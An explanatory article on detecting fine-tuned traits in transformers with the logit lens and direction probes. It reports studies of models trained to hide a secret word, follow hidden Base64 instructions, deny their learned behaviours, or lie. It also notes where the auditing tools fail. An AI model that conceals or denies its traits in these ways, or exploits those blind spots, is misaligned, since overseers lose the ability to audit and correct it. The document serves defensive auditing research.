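# Detecting learned traits inside transformers: the logit lens and direction probes

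## Transformer activations and learned traits

After a developer trains a language model further on new text, the model may pick an owl more often than it used to when a user wants an animal for a story or a logo. How could anyone detect this preference from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to an answer?

The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. The owl model is hypothetical, but Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a similar real model in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It was a version of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, that had acquired a preference for cats when other researchers trained it on sequences of numbers. Minder and colleagues ran this model and its original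 on random web text and averaged the differences between their activations. When they translated the average difference into vocabulary words, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although they had not chosen the text for any connection to cats.

### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work on tokens. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a token can be a whole word or part of one, and models are usually trained to predict the next token. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process tokens through a stack of layers.

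At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information through it. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward block works on one position alone. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at some position, $a_\ell$ for what the attention block adds and $m_\ell$ for what the feed-forward block adds. Then, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,

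$$h_0 = \text{embedding of the token}, \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

The vector after the last layer, $h_L$, is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the layers wrote. Whatever layer 10 writes about owls is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it by writing the opposite. From here on, "activation" means the residual stream at one layer and one position.

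Before the model turns $h_L$ into a prediction it rescales it. Many current models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma_i$:

$$\text{norm}(h)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}} .$$

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned offset at the end. RMSNorm removes the effect of the vector's length, so doubling every entry leaves the result the same. A trait's effect on the prediction therefore depends on how large a share of the vector it takes up.

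The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then gives one score, a logit, to each token in the vocabulary. It has one row $u_v$ per token $v$, and the logit is the dot product of that row with the normalized vector:

$$z = W_U \,\text{norm}(h_L), \qquad z_v = u_v \cdot \text{norm}(h_L) .$$

This is the order of operations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*; Ferrando and colleagues leave the normalization out of their equation and write the vector to the left of the matrix, which is only a difference of notation. Finally the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

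$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} .$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits, since $p_v/p_w = e^{z_v - z_w}$. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to the logit of "owl" on every prompt and leaves the other logits unchanged. The odds of "owl" against any other token then rise by a factor of about 2.7. A user would notice this increase in a conversation about favourite birds, where "owl" was already likely, but would not notice the same increase in one about tax law, where "owl" started at one in a million.

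### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that has become common in research on planted traits: freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn a small correction to it,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA ,$$

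where $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $k$, $\alpha$ is a constant and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. On GPT-3 the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288. The developer can later merge the correction into $W_0$, and a merged model has no separate adapter for an auditor to inspect. The rank matters for detection. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so for an input $x$ the adapter adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$ times a constant, and this addition lies along $b$ whatever the input. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, put such an adapter on one matrix in one layer, the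 matrix through which the feed-forward block writes to the residual stream, and used it to train models into risky choices or insecure code. So a disposition can enter the residual stream along one direction, though later layers will transform it and adapters of higher rank can write along many.

### What counts as a learned trait

A learned trait is a disposition that a model acquires in training and that shows in its behaviour across many prompts, or under a particular condition. The definition is based on behaviour because if a trait were defined by its activations, every detection would be correct by definition. For example, a single owl in one story is not enough to count as a trait, but a model has one if it mentions owls more often than the original model does across the same large set of prompts.

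In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show how to measure whether a model has learned a behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to show one of 14 behaviours, so that people who build auditing tools can test those tools on models whose trained behaviour is known. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, had another language model score the responses from 0 to 10, and calculated the share that scored 5 or more. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

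Some of these traits are always or nearly always active. Flattery and self-promotion, for example, turn up in many kinds of responses. Other traits are conditional. A secret loyalty to a country may surface only when the conversation reaches geopolitics, and an owl preference could depend on the user writing in French. An auditor who records activations only on prompts that lack the condition may find no sign of the trait. In practice, the boundary between the two kinds is blurry. By the arithmetic above, a constant push towards "owl" inside the model changes the answer only where "owl" was already a contender, so the trait looks conditional from outside.

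### Four claims about a trait

A claim to have found the owl trait in a model's activations could mean that the trait is recoverable from the activations, that it is aligned with output words, that it affects behaviour, or that the model can report it. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one often does not settle the others.

A trait is recoverable if some calculation on the activation, usually a weighted sum of its entries, separates the model with the trait from the model without it, or prompts where the trait is active from prompts where it is not. Researchers usually fit the weights on labelled examples and call the result a linear probe. This standard is easy to meet. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a probe can do well by memorizing which words occur, and researchers introduced control tasks with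 randomly assigned labels to expose this. Similarly, a probe trained to separate prompts about owls from prompts about cars could succeed by recognizing the subject, even if the model had no preference for either.

A trait is aligned with output words if its direction in the residual stream has a large dot product with the unembedding rows of related tokens, here "owl" and perhaps "feather". A trait can be recoverable from the activations without being aligned in this way. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for information that does not translate into words. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint, reports an example from counting. In Qwen3-8B, probes recovered the number of animals in a passage almost perfectly from the activations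 ($R^2$ above 0.99), but the model chose the right digit out of nine only 13.7% of the time, barely above chance. Across the models tested, the directions that encoded the count had cosine similarities of at most 0.032 with the unembedding rows for the digits. Two random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the count directions were nearly unrelated to the digit rows. Retraining just the nine digit rows raised accuracy on the restricted choice to 60.7% but left it at zero when the model wrote freely, so misaligned rows cannot be the whole explanation. Counting is an ability rather than a preference, but the example shows that activations can hold information in a form that is not aligned with the related output words.

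To show that a trait affects behaviour, a researcher has to change the relevant part of the activation and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers, and the gap between them and the features high on both lists was smaller in a held-out test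 (8.5% against 12.2%). Still, a good share of what a probe detects may have little to do with the model's behaviour. Alignment with words doesn't show an effect on behaviour either, because, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, later layers can overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10.

Whether the model can report the trait is a separate question, and two studies that tested self-reports in different ways got different results. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their risk-trained model questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and all of its answers matched its training. For insecure code, the figure was 85%. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations to predict how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations, and the correlation with their actual behaviour was +0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised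 it to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (+0.28). Bozoukov and colleagues wanted a one-word description of a disposition that narrow training had just produced, whereas Blandfort and Pawar wanted a prediction of which situations would bring out a behaviour and how often. An owl model might manage the description but fail at the prediction. It may also fail at both while still showing the trait in full, as in *AuditBench*, where further training taught the models to deny behaviours that they continued to show. For preferences, naming the owl as a favourite animal is the trained behaviour itself, whereas a report would be something like "my training made me favour owls".

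### What the two methods measure

The easiest way to audit a model is to talk to it, and this often works. In *AuditBench*, an automated investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with its best prompting tool, while the logit lens added little on any type of model. Activations are still worth examining because conversation covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. The gains from better prompting largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the strongest training against confessing, though tools that read activations did not make up for the loss.

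The logit lens scores an activation from an intermediate layer against the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last, and returns a ranked list of words. The auditor doesn't need a theory of what the trait might be. If "owl" keeps appearing on prompts about tax law, for example, the auditor can investigate whether the model has a trait involving owls. The method works only to the extent that the trait is aligned with output words.

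A direction probe measures how far an activation, or a change in activations, points along a direction associated with the trait. To find that direction, the auditor normally has to already suspect the trait and have examples with and without it. Because the direction need not correspond to any word, the probe can be useful at layers where the logit lens shows little. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B typically identified the answer to an analogy at earlier layers than the logit lens did. However, that probe was trained on the correct answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait does not have.

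## Reading a trait with the logit lens

The logit lens comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At the middle layers, it often produced sensible guesses at the next token, and these guesses moved closer to the model's final prediction over the later layers.

The calculation takes one line. For layer $\ell$ and token $v$,

$$P^{(\ell)}(v) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)_v ,$$

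which is the form that Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gives. At the last layer this is simply the model's prediction. At an earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. Training only rewards the final prediction, though, so an earlier layer may hold information about owls that is not aligned with output words.

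### The procedure

Suppose an auditor suspects that a fine-tuned model favours owls. The auditor first chooses prompts and the positions to examine in each one. Positions matter because the model uses the activation at each position to predict the next token. In "The logo could show the", the position to examine is the final "the", where an animal could come next. At "logo", the model is predicting "could", so even a strong owl preference has little effect. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) observed this in models that gave hints about a secret word, whose probability often peaked at small words such as "a" and "the".

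The auditor then lists the trait words. "Owl" corresponds to several tokens in most vocabularies, since tokenizers usually encode it differently when it is capitalized, plural or preceded by a space. To find the total probability that a model would answer with a given word, Rana added up the probabilities of as many as eight spellings, counting only cases where the word ended there, so that "Parisian" did not count as "Paris". Translations belong on the list too, as explained below.

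Each trait word, such as "owl", needs control words that would be about as likely in a model without the trait. For an animal preference, these would be other animals of similar frequency, each a single token and absent from the prompt. They also have to fit the grammar. If the text stops at "an", then "eagle" and "otter" would be better controls for "owl" than "cat" and "fox", which can't grammatically come next.

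The auditor should settle both lists before looking at any output. A vocabulary can contain more than a hundred thousand tokens, and some of them will always rank highest. Someone who expects owls and reads the top 200 words will find "night", "wise" or "feather" and take it as support. An auditor with no suspicion yet can start by reading the top words on some of the prompts, as long as the final measurement uses a fixed list and fresh prompts.

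The next step is to apply the formula at every layer. The code is easy to check because the lens at the last layer must reproduce the model's real output probabilities. Rana runs this check on every prompt after mistakenly applying the normalization twice at the last layer in the first version of the study. That mistake and several others meant rerunning all the experiments.

At each layer the auditor records the trait word's probability, its rank in the vocabulary and its margin over the controls. With control words $c_1, \dots, c_K$ the margin is

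$$\text{margin}_\ell = z_{\ell,\text{owl}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{\ell,c_k} ,$$

where $z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$ are the lens's logits at layer $\ell$.

### An example with three tokens

The three measures can lead to quite different conclusions from the same activations. Imagine a model with only three tokens in its vocabulary, and one control word, "cat":

| Token | Middle layer: logit | Middle layer: probability | Late layer: logit | Late layer: probability |
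|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3.0 | 89.6% | 3.0 | 69.0% |
| owl | 0.2 | 5.4% | 2.0 | 25.4% |
| cat | 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.5 | 5.7% |

Between the two layers, the probability of "owl" rises almost fivefold. Its margin over "cat" grows from 0.1 to 1.5, which raises the odds of "owl" against "cat" from about 1.1:1 to about 4.5:1. An auditor who recorded only the rank would miss these changes, because "owl" is second in both layers.

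Here the probability and the margin agree, but they don't have to. Suppose "owl" and "cat" had kept their middle-layer logits and the logit for "the" had fallen from 3.0 to 1.0. The probability of "owl" would have risen to 24.2%, nearly the same as in the table, and an auditor looking at that number alone would report a strong owl signal. But the probability of "cat" would also have risen, to 21.9%. Both would have risen only because the model became less likely to write "the", and the margin between them would still be 0.1.

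The margin doesn't show whether either word is close to being the model's answer. "Owl" could beat "cat" by 1.5 while both sit below fifty thousand other tokens. Rank is useful here because a word might climb from 40,000th place to 30th in the full vocabulary and still have a probability close to zero, and only the rank would make the climb obvious. Margins can also widen in late layers for any pair of words as the model's prediction becomes more certain, so 1.5 means more if the margins between control words, such as "cat" over "fox", stay small at the same layer. It can also be compared with the same margin in the original model.

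### Which layers to trust

Rana's study of instructions of the form "Do not use the word X" illustrates how late a word can appear. Rana collected 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", that have an obvious one-word answer, and gave each to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without an instruction forbidding that answer. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana applied the lens at the position just before the model's answer, and compared the prompts on which the model obeyed with those on which it produced the forbidden word.

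In every curve, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21. It rose only in layers 22 to 27, where the curves for obeying and disobeying also separated. An auditor who stopped at layer 20 would therefore have missed a word the model was about to write. Among prompts where the word had at least an 80% chance without the instruction, its last-layer probability without the instruction averaged 0.94 in the group that went on to disobey and 0.93 in the group that obeyed. With the instruction, the averages were 0.86 and 0.22. In the group that obeyed, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell.

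A second experiment by Rana showed that the activation at layers 20 and 21 already held something that affected the answer, although the lens curves were still flat there. Rana copied the activation at one layer from the run without the instruction into the run with it, and recorded how the final probability of the forbidden word changed. Copying at any layer up to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01, but copying at layers 20 to 23 lowered it by between 0.05 and 0.14 on prompts where the model had disobeyed.

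Part of the reason may be the choice of measure. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand gains about 4.6 in logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary, but the change is too small to see on a plot of probability from 0 to 1. A plot of rank or margin might have shown the word earlier. The information may also not have been aligned with output words yet, in which case the lens would miss it on any of the three measures.

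Rana studied an instruction in a prompt, not a trait acquired in training, and used only one model, so there is no reason to expect an owl preference to appear at layer 22 of another model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence against carrying layer numbers over between models. They applied the lens to ten models from seven families while the models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They tracked the probability of correct and incorrect answers at every layer and found that the patterns differed from model to model. These differences affected DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. With the best settings they could find for each model, DoLa raised accuracy on questions with one right answer from 26% to 32% on the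 original Llama 7B, left it unchanged on Llama 3 8B, and lowered it from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B.

Their curves are also the best argument for control words. The curves for correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Someone who plotted only the correct answers might have mistaken that late rise for the model's knowledge of the truth. Similarly, a late jump in "owl" could just mean that the model has reached the point of choosing an animal.

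It helps to calibrate the lens on the model under audit by running prompts with undisputed answers and noting the layer at which the right word starts to score higher than plausible wrong ones. A flat curve for "owl" below that layer is weak evidence that the trait is absent. Even this calibration may fail on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two older open models, and that representations can drift from layer to layer even where the lens appears to work. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens try to correct for this by first mapping the activation to the final layer.

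### Models trained to keep a secret

The closest thing to a test on learned traits comes from Cywiński and colleagues, who trained models to play a version of Taboo, the party game in which a player describes a word without using it. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer open model from Google, each with its own secret word, always a common noun and a single token. The training conversations consisted of hints and wrong guesses and never included the word itself, so each model had to learn it from the hints.

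They then asked each model for a hint in ten ways, applied the lens at layer 32, and averaged each token's probability over all positions in the response. They dropped the tokens the model had written, since those couldn't be the secret, and kept the most probable of the rest. On at least one of the ten prompts, the secret word was the top token for 35% of the models and among the top five for 75%.

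The second number is less impressive than it sounds, because it means only that for three quarters of the models, the secret word was somewhere in a list of up to 50 candidates, five from each of ten prompts. On a single prompt, the top token was right 16.5% of the time, and the top five contained the word 35% of the time. The most frequent guess across the ten prompts was right for only a quarter of the models. Cywiński and colleagues also chose layer 32 because secret words often showed up there. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a layer that way without first training similar models with known secrets.

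A second language model guessed the word from the hints on at least one of ten prompts for 95% of the models. Playing three rounds of the game and then starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is" worked for 70%. The lens did better than asking outright, which never worked, and better than a set of manipulative prompts (17.5%). But a model whose only task is to hint at a word is close to the easiest possible case, both for the lens and for anyone reading the conversation.

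Later in the year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder and added two other kinds of secret. One group of models still had a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag"). A second group had learned to answer every question as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The third kind, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64 (an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits) and refused to reveal what they meant.

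For each kind of secret, a small language model acted as the auditor. It saw one prompt and one response, with or without a list of the lens's top words, and tried to name the secret. The positions where the lens was read depended on the secret: the markers that open the assistant's turn for the secret word, first-person pronouns in the user's message for gender, and the encoded text itself for the hidden instruction. The scores below are percentages of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the instruction, they are GPT-4's similarity ratings, out of 100, for the best of five guesses.

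| Secret | Ordinary prompts: response only | With lens words | With lens words from the original model | Direct questions: response only | With lens words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 42.1 | 84.0 | 19.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| User's gender | 51.8 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 66.2 |
| Encoded instruction | 23.7 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 21.4 |

For the secret word on ordinary prompts, the lens doubled the auditor's success. The column for the original model shows that words taken the same way from a model without the secret made the auditor's guesses much worse, so not just any list of words would have helped.

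The list behind one of these successes is less clean than the score suggests. It comes from the start of the assistant's turn, just before the "gold" model gave a hint that called its word a metal and a colour. "Gold" came first among the top 100 tokens. The list also included other spellings, "golden", "metal", "medal" and the word for gold in about a dozen languages. "Sorry", "unfortunately" and "apologies" appeared often too, presumably because the model had learned to refuse at that position. The translations fit a wider pattern. When Cywiński and colleagues tried to force the word out by starting the model's answer for it, they mostly failed in English, but the same method worked well when they asked for the word in another language. They think training had suppressed the English token in particular. An auditor who tracks only the English word could miss a trait for the same reason.

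On direct questions, such as a demand to spell out the secret word letter by letter, lens words raised the auditor's success rate only from 1.1% to 4.1%. The model had still learned its word, but as Cywiński and colleagues explain, it could refuse without using it, so on most of these prompts the activations held little that the lens could detect. This is a problem for auditing because most people would try a direct question first. A request for a logo is a better prompt for detecting an owl preference than the question "Do you have any hidden preferences?"

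The training data also made a large difference. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on their special conversations. The secret then appeared so widely in the activations that the lens and similar tools looked far better at finding the secret word than they should have. For the results in the table, they mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. The many high success rates reported in this literature for models with narrow training data probably overstate how well the method works.

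### Traits that no single token names

On ordinary prompts, the lens made the auditor worse at recovering the encoded instructions. These are phrases such as "demonstrate pure outrage", so no single token could express one, and the auditor had to assemble a phrase from candidate words collected at each position. Length was only part of the difficulty, because the lens shows likely next tokens, and inside a Base64 string those are more Base64. Cywiński and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the same layer's activations with the model's input token embeddings, leaving out the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. With the words this comparison produced, the auditor scored 48.8 on ordinary prompts and 52.2 on direct questions, far above the lens on both. The model was decoding the instruction as it went along, and at the token that completed the code for "demonstrate",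 the activation was very similar to that word's embedding.

Names that span several tokens cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Rana's study tracked the first token of the forbidden word, and the main results held up on the 1,071 prompts where the whole word was a single token. Tracking the first token was safe because Rana already knew the word, but it is riskier in an audit, where the word is unknown. If a tokenizer splits "capybara" so that the first piece is "cap", a rise in "cap" could point to capybaras, captains or capital letters. The auditor can add "cap" to the text and see whether the model then ranks the rest of "capybara" above other endings, but this test supplies part of the answer.

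Gender is different because many single tokens express it, but the lens returned words for both genders. The list for a model trained to assume a female user included "Mujer" and "Frauen", the Spanish for "woman" and German for "women", but also "Steve", and a list for the male version included "Anne" and "Jane". Cywiński and colleagues suspect that the model represents the two genders in closely related ways. The highest-ranked gender words consistently matched the correct gender, which suggests that a fixed comparison of female and male names and nouns would have used the evidence better than a small auditor scanning 200 tokens did. The auditor did much better, at 85.4%, with short descriptions of active features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into component features. Several descriptions concerned gender directly, so the auditor no longer had to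 infer it from names. Such descriptions helped less than lens words did with the secret word (62.4% against 84.0%), where the auditor needed only a single token.

Many of the traits that worry auditors are harder to reduce to a word list than any of these. A model doesn't produce the word "flattery" when it flatters a user. An auditor could use proxies, such as "brilliant" and "fantastic" against "decent" and "reasonable", at the point where the model is about to judge a user's poem. If the flattering words score higher in late layers, by a wider margin than in the original model, that is some evidence of flattery. But flattery can also consist of agreeing with a bad argument or leaving out a criticism, and neither has a characteristic next token. This may be one reason why the lens added so little in *AuditBench*, where flattery was among the planted behaviours. If the proxies show nothing,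 the model doesn't lean towards those particular words at those positions, but it may still flatter users.

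## Measuring similarity to a trait direction

An auditor can use a direction probe to look for flattery even though no single word expresses it. The auditor computes the trait direction from examples in which a model flatters and matching examples in which it doesn't.

### Building the direction

The auditor first writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. For example, both prompts might ask for an opinion of the same poem, while the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, asks for lavish praise in one and a frank assessment in the other. The auditor needs many questions and several wordings of each instruction, because otherwise the direction may reflect one poem or one phrase rather than the trait. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts for each trait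 and five against it, then combined each with 30 questions to get 150 activations on each side.

If the direction comes from the model's responses, the auditor also has to check that the model did as instructed. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) generated 400 responses for each trait with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had a different model rate how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They kept responses to prompts asking for the trait only if they scored above 50, and responses to prompts asking for the opposite only if they scored below 50.

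The second step is to record activations at the same position in every example. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses the two most common choices, which are the activation at the last token of the prompt and the average activation over all the tokens of the response.

The token position where activations are recorded shouldn't reveal which group an example belongs to. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem when building a probe for deception. They presented each of 306 true facts as the assistant's words twice, once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that the model could still have finished it with a lie, and recorded activations only on the remaining words,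 which were identical in both versions. A probe on the system prompt could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive". Attention can still carry information about that word into the activations on the fact, so using identical text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The third step is to subtract the averages at each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-},$$

where $\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the average activation with the trait and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ the average without it. This vector is called the difference of means. Anything that contributes equally to both averages, such as the poem or the chat format, cancels out.

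Next the auditor chooses a layer, using examples that were not used to compute the direction. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The auditor then needs a third set of examples for the final result, because the best of 32 layers on one dataset will look a little better than it is.

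The last step is to score new activations, usually in one of two ways. With $\hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert$ as the direction scaled to length 1,

$$\text{projection} = h \cdot \hat v, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{h \cdot \hat v}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the average was (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it. The difference of means is (2, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0) and the projection is the first entry. A new activation of (4, 3) has a projection of 4. Its length is 5, so its cosine with the direction is 0.8. Doubling the activation to (8, 6) doubles the projection to 8 but leaves the cosine at 0.8.

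Neither score has a natural zero yet. The average without flattery still scores positive, with a projection of 1 and a cosine of 0.71, because all these activations lie to the right of the origin. Centring fixes this by subtracting a reference point from each activation before scoring it. Here the reference point is the midpoint between the two averages, (2, 1). The new activation becomes (2, 2), with a projection of 2 and a cosine of 0.71.

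| Activation | Projection | Cosine | Centred projection | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), average with the trait | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1), average without it | 1 | 0.71 | −1 | −1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (8, 6) | 8 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.77 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.89 | −1 | −0.89 |

Readers can interpret a cosine of 0.71 only if the auditor says whether it is centred. The average activation without the trait scores 0.71 before centring, while an activation that scores 0.71 after centring is well on the flattering side.

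Centring matters more for the cosine than for the projection. It lowers every projection by the same amount, which changes the threshold but not the order of the examples or the AUROC. However, it can reverse the order of the cosines. In the last row, (1, 0.5) has a higher uncentred cosine than (4, 3), although it lies on the side without the trait. After centring, doubling a vector can also change its cosine, as the rows for (4, 3) and (8, 6) show.

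The projection is the better score for following one model at one layer, because it preserves the size of a change. If the auditor projects the same prompt's activations in the original and the fine-tuned model, the reference point even drops out of the comparison:

$$(h_{\text{tuned}} - c)\cdot \hat v - (h_{\text{orig}} - c)\cdot \hat v = (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{orig}})\cdot \hat v .$$

Raw projections are hard to compare across models because activation lengths differ. In the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the typical length varied by a factor of about 80. They divided each change in projection by the length of the original model's average activation. This puts the models on a common scale and preserves the size differences between changes, which cosine similarity would have removed.

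Changes between models can need centring too. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports on 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, most of them trained towards a different trait. For each version, the researchers averaged the change in activations from the original model over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between these changes were positive, even for traits that looked like opposites in behaviour. This was largely because about half the length of each change lay along an axis that all 24 versions shared, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. If a suspect model has moved in a similar direction to a model known to flatter, this may therefore only show that both were fine-tuned. Subtracting the average change of several unrelated fine-tunes helps, although in this experiment the behavioural opposites still didn't have opposite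 directions afterwards.

### Difference of means and trained probes

Instead of subtracting averages, an auditor can train a classifier. A logistic probe estimates the probability that an activation has the trait as

$$P(\text{trait} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} ,$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the labelled examples come out as correctly as possible. The vector $w$ is then the trait direction, and $b$ sets the threshold, so the probe doesn't need separate centring.

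The two methods can give different directions because the difference of means ignores how activations vary within each group. Suppose the averages are still (3, 1) and (1, 1), but the first entry rises both when the model flatters and when a poem is good, while the second rises only when the poem is good. The two entries will then rise and fall together within each group, say with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

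The second entry can't identify flattery on its own, since its average is 1 in both groups, but a good classifier still uses it to correct for the poem's effect on the first entry. The best direction here is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means. If the activations follow a bell curve, using this direction raises the AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.99. The new activation (4, 3) lies twice as far from the midpoint as the average flattering example along the difference of means, but less than half as far along the classifier's direction, because its high second entry suggests that the poem was simply good.

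The general formula for this direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain that no other direction separates the groups better if both follow a bell curve with the same covariance, and that a logistic probe would find this direction too, given unlimited data. If the activations vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma$ has no effect and the formula gives the difference of means.

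An activation has thousands of entries and the auditor may have only a few hundred examples, in which case the estimate of $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards the difference of means, so the result depends partly on the auditor's choice of $\lambda$. Logistic probes have a similar problem because many directions can separate a few hundred examples perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one training returns.

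The two directions can be almost identical or almost unrelated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for two traits in two models. For compassion, their average cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models resolve conflicting instructions, reports an average absolute cosine of only 0.069 in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, although both directions separated the examples cleanly. So an auditor shouldn't conclude that a probe has found *the* direction of a trait just because it classifies well.

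A simple test of whether a direction is at least repeatable is to split the examples in half, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine between the two. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) applies this test repeatedly to both methods. In one model, with English text read at the last token, the average cosine was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for the logistic probe. For Hausa text, the averages were 0.71 and 0.30. Both methods failed on Yoruba text, with averages of 0.11 and −0.02. A single run on the full data would still have produced a direction, with no sign that it wasn't repeatable.

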